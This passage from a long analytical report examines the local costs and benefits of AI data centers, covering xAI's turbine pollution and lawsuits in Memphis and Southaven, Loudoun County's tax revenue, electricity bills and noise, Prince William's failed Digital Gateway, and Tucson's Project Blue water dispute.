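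The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed in January 2026, saying that turbines like these need permits before they can run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the NAACP. But the EPA's new standards are lenient on temporary turbines, letting new ones that stay up to 24 months emit nitrogen oxides at 25 parts per million, more than twelve times the limit in the Memphis permit.

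The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over the Southaven turbines, and in May it asked the court to shut them down. In June the US Department of Justice moved to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four privately owned frontier models able to support national security work. On October 19 the court refused to dismiss the case. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) reports that the court found the law gives the government no right to end a citizens' lawsuit on its own, though the department may still take part.

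On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She accepted that Mississippi had told the company it needed no permit, but said the state's view did not bind the court, and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the decision did not settle whether xAI broke the law. But the ruling leaves the company without its main defense in that court.

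Mississippi had meanwhile made its own agreement with xAI. An order of July 2026 bars the company from bringing in more turbines and requires it to remove each existing one by a set date. A September amendment moved most of the deadlines for turbines without modern controls to between March and July 2027, almost two years after the first turbines arrived. The turbines with modern controls must all stop by the end of 2026, so those left in January 2027 will be dirtier on average than the fleet was in December.

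In November, Mississippi accused the company of starting construction on another data center, this one in Southaven, without the necessary water permits. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026) reports that the company is cooperating to resolve the matter.

### What the turbines put into the air

A turbine burns gas at temperatures high enough to make the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs and can make asthma worse. It also helps form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a single oxygen atom, which joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone. Nitric oxide would normally destroy the ozone as it turned back into nitrogen dioxide. But vapors from fuel, solvents and trees help convert it back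 without using up ozone, so the ozone accumulates. This takes time and sunshine, so a turbine's contribution to ozone appears mostly farther downwind.

Nitrogen oxides also turn slowly into nitrate particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. The turbines also emit soot, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Selective catalytic reduction removes about 90% of the nitrogen oxides by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing it over a catalyst. Only 14 of the 69 turbines in Southaven had this equipment.

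The early evidence about Colossus 1 was mixed. In June 2025 the city of Memphis had a contractor test the air at three places on two days, and announced that the tests had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured. The contractor did not measure ozone, and two days of testing are too few to show much about pollution that changes with the wind. Two months later, *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) linked the data center to surges of pollution in a historically Black part of the city.

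The evidence from Southaven is much stronger. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used a satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every daylight hour. They took the amount within 5 kilometers of the turbines, subtracted the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometers away, and compared the result with the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. The increase in August and September was more than twice as large. Data from a second satellite showed that no other place among 656 urban locations in the United States had an increase this unusual in any year since 2020.

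Several other results suggest that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as xAI added turbines without catalytic controls, stretched downwind, and was strongest when there was little wind to carry the exhaust away. Two other gas plants nearby would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase. It was small until March 2026, while the fleet was below 700 megawatts, so a smaller data center with its own turbines might not cause an increase that a satellite could detect.

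A satellite measures all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the upper part of the lower atmosphere, not just the amount in the air people breathe. Ground monitors would measure that amount, but the nearest one the government has recently used is 25 kilometers away, outside the affected area, and federal data through May 2026 contained no 2026 readings from it. Qiang and colleagues also found that Mississippi left the turbines out of its plan for limiting ozone in the county, though the plan projects emissions through 2036.

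The amount the turbines emit is less certain. Qiang and colleagues calculated an average of 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour from the number and type of turbines and the hours they ran. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated emissions from satellite images of the plume. They averaged the images over two-week periods, rotated them to align the wind direction, and subtracted the levels measured before the turbines arrived. The method gave figures that were too low when tested on seven power plants with monitors in their stacks, so they multiplied the result by 1.78. Their average after February 2026 was 870 kilograms an hour, give or take 165.

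The higher figure is hard to reconcile with what is known about the turbines. It would come to about 7,600 metric tons a year, while the NAACP's lawyers say only that the plant can emit more than 5,000 US tons (about 4,500 metric tons). It would also require the turbines to emit more than twice as much per unit of electricity as similar ones did in stack tests. Gas deliveries to the site fit the lower figure better. But even the lower figure is almost five times the 47 kilograms an hour that regulators would allow from the permanent plant, and the higher one is about nineteen times that limit.

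Qiang and colleagues then put their lower figure into a model of how pollution spreads and affects health. The model gave about 4.4 early deaths a year from the nitrate particles, and a second model gave 6.0. Using more recent evidence on how deadly such particles are would raise the first estimate to 8.5. If Gauld and colleagues are right about emissions, the same model would give roughly 18. These estimates exclude soot from the turbines, ozone, and the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma. They are calculations, and death records could not confirm so few extra deaths.

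Most of the deaths in the model also occur far from the turbines, half of them more than about 150 kilometers away, because nitrate forms slowly. When Qiang and colleagues added soot and sulfur dioxide to the comparison, a unit of electricity from the turbines did about as much damage as one from the regional grid, which still burns coal. But grid power would have spread the damage around many distant power stations, so the comparison may not reassure residents of Whitehaven. The turbines would have done less harm than the grid if all of them had had catalytic controls.

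### Who lives there and what they receive

About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found a marked increase in nitrogen dioxide. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, although Mississippi approved the turbines. About 76% of the area's residents are Black, including 93% of those on the Tennessee side. Some 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 18% in the county that includes Memphis and 10% in the one that includes Southaven.

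Southwest Memphis had bad air long before xAI came. It has an oil refinery, a steel mill and a power station. Chunrong Jia and Jeffery Foran estimated in 2013 that toxic chemicals in the air gave residents a cancer risk about four times the national average. Boxtown, a neighborhood near Colossus 1, is a close-knit Black community founded by people freed from slavery. Across the state line, the American Lung Association gave DeSoto County an F in 2026 for its number of high-ozone days, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*.

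The people closest to the Southaven turbines complain most about the noise. Gaffney visited Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house there for $79,000 about eleven years ago and describes a constant drone that keeps her children awake. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but it has done little to help. Logsdon's husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. Law360's *xAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a proposed class action that some Southaven residents have brought over the noise and their home values. In August, the residents were opposing xAI's request to dismiss it. Akers's *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* reports that neighbors of the Memphis site brought their own class action in September.

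The city's case for xAI rests mainly on tax revenue. Fortune (2025) quotes Memphis mayor Paul Young as saying that the project received no tax incentives or public money. A city ordinance requires that a quarter of xAI's Memphis property tax go to neighborhoods within five miles of the data center. This is better than what many host communities get, because it directs money to the people who bear the harm. Mississippi was more generous to the company and exempted the Southaven data center from several state taxes. Its governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court in support of xAI and cited about $20 billion of investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

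xAI and its local supporters have also promised a few hundred permanent jobs and an $80 million plant to clean city wastewater for cooling. Memphis drinks from an aquifer of unusually pure water, and the wastewater plant would let the data centers and some nearby industry stop drawing on it. This would be a real and lasting benefit, but only once the plant is running. It remains unclear when that will be, or how many of the jobs have gone to people who live nearby.

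### Is it a sacrifice zone?

In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, Laura Thoms accuses the government of "turning our communities into sacrifice zones" so that companies can build faster. Thoms works for Earthjustice, whose lawyers are suing xAI, so strong language is to be expected, but much of the definition of a sacrifice zone fits this case.

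Residents had very little say. xAI started the turbines at both sites before anyone held a hearing on a permit for them, and in Southaven a letter from the regulator replaced the whole permit process. When people objected to the turbines during the review of the permanent plant, the state declined to consider the objections because the turbines needed no construction permit. Most of the people under the plume live in Tennessee and can't vote in Mississippi. Lawsuits have given residents some influence, but only after the turbines had been running for months, and over the federal government's objections.

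The noise and nitrogen dioxide are concentrated near the turbines, where many residents are poor and already had bad air. The deaths the model estimates are less concentrated there, so they should not all be described as deaths in Memphis.

It is harder to say whether the harm will last. If xAI finishes the permanent plant and removes the temporary turbines by the middle of 2027, emissions of nitrogen oxides should fall by about four-fifths, even on the lower estimate. Two or three years of bad air matter a good deal to a child with asthma, but they are not permanent damage like that of a strip mine. But the deadlines have already moved once, and the permanent plant may be as loud as the temporary turbines.

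As with any data center, the profits and the computing go mostly elsewhere. Memphis does get tax revenue, including property tax on the computers, and under the ordinance part of that revenue should reach the neighborhoods around the data centers. The residents of Logsdon's street in Mississippi have no claim on that money, though they live with the noise from the power plant that supplies the computers.

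The area around the Southaven turbines is therefore nearly a sacrifice zone, and would clearly be one if the temporary turbines became permanent in practice. No measurements so far show that xAI alone has caused the devastating harm to health that David Boyd's definition requires. In southwest Memphis, the stronger argument is that xAI added to a burden that other industries had already created.

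### What xAI lost

So far, xAI has lost very little. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, listed Colossus 2 in September as the world's largest operating AI data center, at an estimated 946 megawatts. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its first sale of shares in June, two months after the NAACP sued. The Pentagon, which had given xAI a contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer, supported xAI in court. If sabotage means that a company's treatment of its neighbors stopped it from building, the opposite happened here, since Colossus 2 might still be short of power if xAI had waited for the permanent plant.

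The penalties in the NAACP's lawsuit would do little to change this. The law allows up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as one violation, xAI could owe at most about $3.4 million a day. At Cleanview's rate, a data center the size of Colossus 2 can bring in $26 million to $31 million a day. That is revenue, not profit, and xAI uses much of Colossus 2 to train Grok, which earns money only later. Even so, a company that expected the largest possible fine might have decided to go ahead.

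An order to turn off the turbines would be far more expensive. If the court issued one before the permanent plant was ready, xAI could lose much of its use of the data center. Judge Brown's October ruling makes that outcome more likely than it was in the summer. The residents' class actions could add to the cost. xAI may have only postponed these expenses, but it has gained many months of computing in a race where a few months matter.

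Other companies may face some of the consequences of what xAI did. In October the EPA sent the White House a proposed rule on nonroad combustion turbines for review, and the rule could affect anyone who wants to power a data center with them. Memphis has also become a well-known example for people who oppose data centers elsewhere. Lanier was talking about Silicon Valley as a whole, and one company can gain from conduct that causes problems for the others. But there seems to be no count of projects that failed because of what happened in Memphis, so any estimate of this effect is a guess.

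xAI could probably have avoided much of the dispute over air pollution at a modest price. Seven of the first eight turbines in Southaven had catalytic controls, so such machines were available, though perhaps not 69 of them. Qiang and colleagues put the cost of the controls at $13,100 to $14,300 for each metric ton of nitrogen oxides removed, if a new turbine uses them for 30 years. For the Southaven fleet that comes to a little over $20 million a year, less than a day of revenue at Cleanview's rate. If xAI had to bear the whole cost of the equipment in a single year, the bill would be very roughly $200 million, or about a week's revenue.

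## Northern Virginia: tax revenue, electricity bills and noise

Many of the people who live near xAI's turbines are poor, and their air was bad before the company arrived. By contrast, Loudoun County, Virginia, in Washington's outer suburbs, has the highest median household income of any county in the country. Its officials spent years inviting data centers in, and it now collects roughly a billion dollars a year in taxes from them. If any place can host many data centers without becoming a sacrifice zone, Loudoun should be able to.

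In *The Joys of Data Centers*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Britschgi (2026) argues that it has. He writes that data centers pay for much of the county's budget while putting little demand on its roads and schools, that they make less noise and fumes than almost any other use of land, and that they don't have to raise anyone's electricity bill. The evidence from Virginia supports the first claim much better than the other two.

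### How Loudoun became the largest cluster

Northern Virginia had a head start in data centers because much of the early internet ran through it. America Online had its headquarters in Loudoun County, networks exchanged traffic nearby, and companies laid a lot of fiber-optic cable. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator classified data centers as office buildings, so companies could build them "by right" across large parts of the county, without a vote by elected officials.

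The 2008 financial crisis gave the county a reason to seek more data centers. Its economy depended heavily on housing, and Buddy Rizer, its director of economic development, recalls in NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’* that the county lost a third of its tax base almost overnight. Rizer had fiber, power and empty buildings to offer. He told City Journal that data centers suited a fast-growing county because they bring in tax revenue and "don't put a drain on services".

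Virginia helped in 2010 by exempting large data centers from sales tax on their equipment. To qualify, a company had to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that paid at least one and a half times the county's average wage, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The cluster then attracted more data centers, because companies that exchange a lot of data want their computers close together.

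The total floor area of Loudoun's data centers more than doubled between 2016 and 2020 and more than doubled again by 2025, to nearly 50 million square feet. The county has well over 200 data centers, and companies plan another 117. Loudoun and its neighbors together have about 13% of the world's data center capacity.

### What the county collects and what the state gives up

Most of Loudoun County's revenue from data centers comes from a tax on the computers inside them. The county taxes this equipment at $4.15 a year for every $100 of assessed value and homes at $0.805, according to the Blue Ridge Leader, a local newspaper. A company with equipment assessed at $100 million therefore pays $4.15 million a year, and the owner of a $750,000 house pays about $6,000. The assessed value of computers drops quickly as they age, but data centers replace them every few years, which restores the revenue.

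In February 2025 the county administrator said data centers supplied 38% of the county's general fund revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Britschgi gives a lower figure of about 30%, probably because it is the same revenue as a share of a larger total. Estimates of the revenue from data centers range from almost $1 billion in property taxes in 2025, in Washington Examiner's *Data centers*, to $1.3 billion a year.

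Homeowners benefit from this. Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* points out that Arlington County, which has almost no data centers, raised its property tax rate from $0.838 per $100 in 2008 to $1.033 in 2025, while Loudoun's rate fell. On a $750,000 house, the gap between the two counties' current rates is about $1,700 a year. The counties differ in many other ways, so data centers can't explain the whole gap, but they clearly explain a good part of it.

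The drawback is that Loudoun depends on data centers for tax revenue. They make up 71% of the business property the county taxes, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), which describes the tax base as extremely imbalanced. If companies replaced their computers less often, the county would lose revenue within a year or two and have to cut spending or raise the tax on homes. The county may also find it hard to refuse new data centers.

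Prince William County, to the south, collects much less. In 2025 it raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 and expected $18 million more a year from data centers, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). That implies the tax raises about $166 million a year in total.

Loudoun's gain comes partly at the state's expense. Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data centers $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the legislature's program evaluator. By 2025 the saving had grown to $1.9 billion. JLARC later estimated that each dollar exempted brings the state about 48 cents in other revenue, according to GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a George Mason University policy brief.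 If that ratio still holds, the exemption costs the state about $1 billion a year, roughly what Loudoun collects, so taxpayers in counties with no data centers are in effect helping to pay for Loudoun's schools.

The exemption divided Virginia's Democrats in 2026. The state senate wanted to end it, while Governor Abigail Spanberger and the lower house preferred to keep or reform it. In June they compromised by keeping the exemption and adding a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centers use, up to $600 million a year in total. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts will owe about $9.6 million a year. The state will spend the money on general services. Some of it will go to transit in Arlington and Alexandria and to Fairfax County's budget, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*, though most of the data centers are elsewhere.

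Jobs are a weaker argument for data centers than taxes. JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but about 59,000 are in construction and only 15,000 in running the finished buildings. A building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, and as many as 1,500 people may work on it at the busiest point. Once it opens, it needs about 50 workers, half of them on contract. Britschgi counts this as an advantage, since 50 workers cause little traffic and bring few children into the schools. He is right that this helps the county's budget, but residents who hoped for a job there may not consider it an advantage.

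Calling construction jobs "temporary" can be misleading, because an electrician in Loudoun can work steadily for years by moving from one site to the next. But that work lasts only as long as companies keep building, and land there is running short.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center's effect on electricity bills is harder to judge than its effect on taxes, because it can raise or lower what other customers pay. A utility has large fixed costs, mostly for power plants and lines it has already built, which it recovers from its customers over decades. A data center shares those costs, but it may also require the utility to build more.

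The cost of the substation and lines that serve only the data center is easy to trace to it, though every customer pays for them if the utility treats them as part of the general network. The cost of lines farther away is harder to assign because they serve many users.

The data center also needs power plants to supply it. Utilities can build these, but many also buy capacity, a promise that a plant will be available when demand is highest. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, buys capacity through an auction. It forecasts demand, accepts offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough, and pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer accepted. When expected demand rises faster than companies can build plants, the price rises for all capacity, including capacity from old plants that cost no more to run than before.

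In the auction for the year that began in June 2025, the price in most of the region rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total. The region has about 65 million people, and Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, argues that data centers have raised bills even for those who have never been near one. The effect is smaller for a utility that owns most of its plants, since it both pays and receives the higher price.

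Finally, regulators divide the costs among classes of customer, such as homes, small businesses and large industrial users. They usually divide them by each class's share of demand, which they can measure in several ways. If they look only at the coldest morning of the year, when homes use a lot of electricity for heating, homes get a large share of the costs. If they average the peaks of all twelve months, data centers get more, because they use about as much power in a mild April as in January.

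In a hypothetical example, a utility has fixed costs of $200 million a year and peak demand of 1,000 megawatts. Its 300,000 homes account for 600 megawatts and businesses for 400. The utility divides its fixed costs by share of peak demand, so the homes pay $120 million, or $400 each. Then a data center adds 250 megawatts to peak demand.

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Paid by all homes | Paid by each home |
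|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $200 million | $120 million | $400 |
| Spare capacity; new equipment costs $10 million a year | $210 million | $101 million | $336 |
| New plants and lines cost $100 million a year; everyone shares | $300 million | $144 million | $480 |
| Same new plants and lines; the data center pays for them | $300 million | $120 million | $400 |
| Everyone shared, and then the data center closes | $300 million | $180 million | $600 |

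Other customers' bills fall if the data center adds less than $50 million a year in costs, because they already pay $200,000 per megawatt. Above $50 million, their bills rise unless the utility charges the data center separately. When everyone shares the $100 million, the data center pays only $60 million of the cost it adds. The last row shows the risk of building for a customer who may leave.

### What has happened to Virginia's bills

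In 2024 JLARC found that data centers in Virginia were paying the full cost of their electricity service, but it expected that to change as demand outgrew the existing power plants and lines. It estimated that by 2040 a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 more a month, before inflation, if the state met half the projected growth in demand, and $37 more if it met all of it.

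On November 25, 2025, the State Corporation Commission, which regulates Dominion, issued a *Final Order* approving rates that add $11.24 a month to a typical household's bill in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027. The bill had been about $150. Other charges bring the increase for 2026 to about $16 a month, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*. The commission gave no figure for how much of the increase was due to data centers, and it also cited the rising cost of materials and labor.

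But it did publish figures on whether each class of customer had been paying enough, comparing what Dominion earned from the class with what the utility had invested to serve it. At the end of 2024, Dominion earned a 6.28% return from its largest steady users, most of them data centers, which was less than it earned from households or any other class except outdoor lighting. Its return from other large businesses was 20.75%. JLARC's finding can still be right for the earlier period it studied, and customers can cover their costs while contributing less profit than others.

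The commission's remedy was a new class, GS-5, for customers that need at least 25 megawatts and use it steadily. From January 2027, customers signing new contracts must commit for 14 years and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation, even if they use less. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum payments for the remaining years, unless another customer takes over the capacity. These terms mainly address the risk in the last row of the example, and they don't bind data centers that signed earlier.

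How the costs are divided makes a modest difference to household bills. In *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026), the commission estimated in February that a new division of costs the legislature was discussing would cut a typical household's bill by about $5.52 a month in 2027.

On July 31, 2026, the commission also ruled that data centers must pay for the substations and lines that connect them to the grid. E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* reports that Dominion and large technology companies wanted more time for the earlier changes to work. Amazon opposed mandatory charges, while Google supported letting large customers pay voluntarily, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Amazon's position is hard to reconcile with the industry's frequent claim that it wants to pay its own way. The order also changed how Dominion divides its other transmission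 costs to reflect the growth expected from data centers. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that this cut a planned increase for households from $2.90 a month to $0.94.

In response to worries about bills, Britschgi quotes the energy analyst Marc Oestreich, who found that states where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found much the same for 2019 to 2024. These studies describe the situation in the second row of the example. For most of those years, many states had spare capacity, and new customers helped pay for it.

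The result doesn't carry over to a region that has run out of spare capacity. Dominion must now build a great deal at today's prices, and PJM's auctions have become far more expensive. Bacon's Rebellion, which defends data centers, reports that electricity bills in Virginia rose 13% in a year, compared with 6% nationally. It says that data centers are a factor but not the biggest one, which may well be true. Even so, demand and bills have both grown rapidly in Virginia, so Britschgi can't rely on the general pattern there.

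Loudoun's residents gain far more from the tax revenue than they lose to higher electricity bills. Masley, a blogger who defends data centers, puts the revenue at about $2,800 per resident per year and the effect on an average bill at about $6 a month. Even at JLARC's highest estimate, a household would pay $444 more a year. But Dominion's customers in other counties pay the same rates and get none of Loudoun's revenue. On bills and taxes, this is the reverse of a sacrifice zone, because the area designated for data centers gains money while people elsewhere pay much of the cost.

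### Noise and house prices

The noise stays in Loudoun, and only some residents hear it. JLARC found that about a third of Virginia's data centers are near homes. It blamed local governments for this, because some, including Loudoun in 2000, did not classify data centers as industrial buildings. Most data centers draw no noise complaints. The rest give off a constant low-frequency hum that is too quiet to damage hearing and rarely breaks a noise ordinance, though some neighbors say it affects their well-being.

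Britschgi puts the hum at 40 to 59 decibels, "a little louder than a library", but people have to sleep near it. The World Health Organization's European office recommended in 2009 that average noise outside homes at night stay below 40 decibels, the bottom of his range. A sound 10 decibels higher seems about twice as loud, so 59 decibels would seem nearly four times as loud as 40. The usual decibel scale also gives little weight to low frequencies, which pass through walls more easily than high ones. JLARC recommended that the state let local governments set limits designed for low-frequency noise. The ordinary noise ordinances carry a maximum civil penalty of $500, a negligible amount for a data center operator.

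Residents' experiences can vary widely within Loudoun County. *What's It Like Inside a Data Center?* (Marx, 2026), an essay in The Nation, describes a 2025 visit to a seemingly comfortable neighborhood in Ashburn, the center of the county's data center cluster. The neighborhood has large houses, clean lawns and a playground. A thick line of trees hides most of the data center behind it, but not the high-voltage lines above, and Marx thinks the trees let residents avoid thinking about what is there. Another data center, owned by Microsoft, stood across a neighborhood lake.

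A few miles away in Sterling, Jessica Medeiros lives down the street from Vantage VA2, a blue building four city blocks long. Quart (2026) in *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley* reports that VA2 has no grid connection and runs on gas turbines, as xAI's data centers in Memphis did at first, with diesel generators as backup. Medeiros pointed out where the soot usually falls. In July another Sterling resident said noise and fumes from a data center's generators had forced him out of his home, according to Williams (2026) in *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*.

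JLARC found that backup generators produce less than 4% of the region's nitrogen oxides, because operators seldom run them. This supports Britschgi's claim about emissions from an ordinary data center. But the finding is weak evidence about VA2, where turbines are the main power supply, or about the air beside a running generator. No measurements from Medeiros's street seem to have been published, so the evidence of harm there still comes from residents' reports.

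The evidence so far doesn't show that all this has lowered house prices. Researchers at George Mason University's Center for Regional Analysis found that homes in Northern Virginia sold for more the closer they were to a data center. This doesn't mean that buyers like data centers, because the buildings are in parts of the region with good roads and many well-paid jobs, which also attract buyers. A study of the whole region can also miss a drop in prices on the few streets where the noise is worst. A better test would track the prices of the same homes before and after a loud data center opened nearby, and compare them with similar homes out of earshot.

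Loudoun as a whole is not a sacrifice zone. Its residents receive large benefits, most are not bothered by noise, and they elect the board that controls zoning. A street like Medeiros's is harder to judge, since the people there live with the turbines and get the same low tax rate as someone ten miles away. Unlike Memphis, Loudoun doesn't appear to reserve a share of its revenue for the people closest to the buildings, though its revenue is much larger and it could easily afford to.

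### The Digital Gateway

The region's biggest dispute was in Prince William County. It began in late 2020, when some residents who owned land along Pageland Lane, a rural road beside the Manassas National Battlefield, approached members of the county board because they wanted to sell to data center developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). QTS and Compass Datacenters planned a campus of about 22 million square feet there, which supporters called the largest in the world. It would have had almost half as much floor space as all of Loudoun's data centers combined.

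The sellers would have taken the money and moved away, leaving their neighbors beside the new buildings. The county board changed its long-term plan for the area in November 2022. Seven months later its chair, who supported the project, lost her party's primary to a candidate who opposed it. In December 2023, before the new members took office, the board approved the rezonings 4 to 3 after a hearing that lasted about 27 hours. The American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group that sued to stop the project, says the vote went against the advice of the county's planning staff.

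Twelve residents and the Oak Valley Homeowners Association also sued, and won on a narrow procedural point. Virginia law requires a county to properly advertise a rezoning hearing and make the documents available in time for people to prepare. In August 2025 Judge Kimberly Irving ruled that Prince William had not done so and voided the rezonings. The Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on March 31, 2026. Boleman (2026) explains in *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio* that the rezonings were void from the start, as if the board had never voted. The law firm Williams Mullen, in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), takes the ruling as a warning that even a very large project can fail over procedure.

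The county and Compass gave up in April. QTS continued alone until July 2, when it withdrew its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). QTS said the county had lost tens of billions of dollars in investment. WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) reports that on July 7 the county board unanimously rejected another data center plan, covering almost 2,000 acres.

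Neighbors turned out in large numbers against the project and helped defeat the board's chair, but the board approved it anyway. The neighbors stopped it only because the county had made mistakes in its notices, so they did not have the "effective veto" over data centers that Britschgi writes zoning laws give them. The courts left the 2022 plan in place, so a developer could apply again, though the present board seems unlikely to agree.

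The case supports Lanier's idea of self-sabotage better than Memphis does. QTS and Compass spent years on a project beside a Civil War battlefield, relied on a board that was about to leave office, and ended up with nothing. But the county was responsible for the notices, and the companies might have lost even if they had treated everyone well, because many opponents objected to the site itself.

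Data centers have also become less popular statewide. Surveys by The Washington Post and George Mason's Schar School found that the share of Virginians who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. In another poll, about 72% of the state's voters opposed the sales tax exemption. Britschgi, however, cited a December 2025 poll when he wrote that voters "aren't too agitated about data centers". Tax revenue grew as support fell, so revenue alone has not kept the industry popular.

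Loudoun's board ended by-right approval in March 2025, but applications already filed can proceed under the old rules. In September 2026 it voted to stop acting on data centers and electrical substations for 12 months. Quart found that the activists behind the pause were mostly people in their fifties and sixties who wanted to protect their homes, and some refused to criticize AI. A better pitch for AI would have done little to win them over. The pause may also delay some approved data centers, since they can't open without power and may need a new substation to get it.

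## Tucson and Utah's Hansel Valley: water, secrecy and approval

Opponents of the Digital Gateway knew which companies wanted to build beside the battlefield, and they had about three years to organize. Residents near two desert sites in the West had much less information or time. In Tucson, Arizona, the county agreed to sell land for a data center without telling the public who would use it. In Hansel Valley, Utah, a state authority approved a far larger project in about an hour, and the county consented ten days later. Water was a central worry in both places. Tucson's city council controlled the water the developer wanted and refused to supply it. The commissioners of Box Elder County, which includes Hansel Valley, believed they had little power to refuse the project.

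### Project Blue

Project Blue is the code name for a data center campus on 290 acres of desert southeast of Tucson. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, builds data centers for other companies to use. *Project Blue*, an entry in the trade directory Data Center Map, lists a planned investment of $3.6 billion and up to ten buildings with a capacity of 600 megawatts. Running steadily at that level, the campus would use as much electricity as 500,000 average American homes, roughly the number in metropolitan Tucson.

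Pima County, which owned the land, had signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which officials promise not to reveal what a company tells them. Developers ask for these agreements because sellers raise their prices once they know that a very rich company is buying, and because rivals could learn where the company plans to expand. A county that refuses to sign may lose the project to another county. But residents can't find out how the customer has behaved in other towns if they don't know its name.

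On June 17, 2025, the county's Board of Supervisors approved the rezoning and agreed to sell the land to Beale. According to the City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue*, the sale depended on the city annexing the site, which would have let the city's water utility serve it. A month after the vote, local reporters found a county record naming the customer as Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

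The annexation condition gave the city its own decision to make, and it held public meetings first. At the first meeting, on July 31, Beale presented its expected water use, shown in slides from the City of Tucson (2025). The figures are in acre-feet, the usual unit for water in the West. An acre-foot is enough to cover an acre a foot deep, or about 326,000 gallons. In Arizona, it supplies about three households for a year, while an acre of alfalfa, a water-intensive crop grown for cattle feed, needs about six acre-feet. The last row of the table gives the smaller amount the project now has permits to pump.

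| Project Blue's water | Acre-feet per year | Households that use as much | Acres of alfalfa that use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site, at the start | 440 | 1,300 | 73 |
| First site, complete | 870 | 2,600 | 145 |
| Both sites Beale planned, complete | 1,910 | 5,700 | 320 |
| Groundwater permits after the redesign | 96 | 290 | 16 |

The two sites together would have taken about 6% of Tucson's reclaimed water (treated wastewater) and less than 1% of the city's total water supply. Beale offered to spend more than $100 million to bring reclaimed water to that side of the city. It also promised to be "net water positive" by paying for projects that saved or secured as much water as it consumed. But AZ Luminaria (2025) reported that the company would have needed drinking water for several years before the reclaimed supply was ready.

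In August 2025 the council voted unanimously to end the annexation talks, and the crowd in its chambers cheered. It later passed an ordinance that requires data centers and other large water users to apply for city approval, including council review. After the vote, Beale Infrastructure said in a statement that the city had invited it into a partnership and had announced on May 30 that the plans struck the right balance between growth and water security. If so, Beale had spent months winning over the city's staff, who could not approve the annexation, while the voters who could pressure the council knew very little.

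### How cooling trades water for electricity

Beale Infrastructure decided to build outside the city limits, without the city's water. Its new design, which the company says it developed with the county supervisors, uses air cooling and a closed loop and consumes no other water for industrial cooling.

Evaporative cooling works well in a desert because dry air takes up water readily. When the air in Tucson is 40°C (104°F), evaporation can cool water to a little over 20°C. A sealed radiator in the same air can't cool its fluid below 40°C, however fast the fans turn. If the computers need cooler fluid than that, a chiller has to cool it further. Like a refrigerator, the chiller compresses a gas until it is hotter than the outside air so that heat will flow out, and the compressor has to work harder on hotter days.

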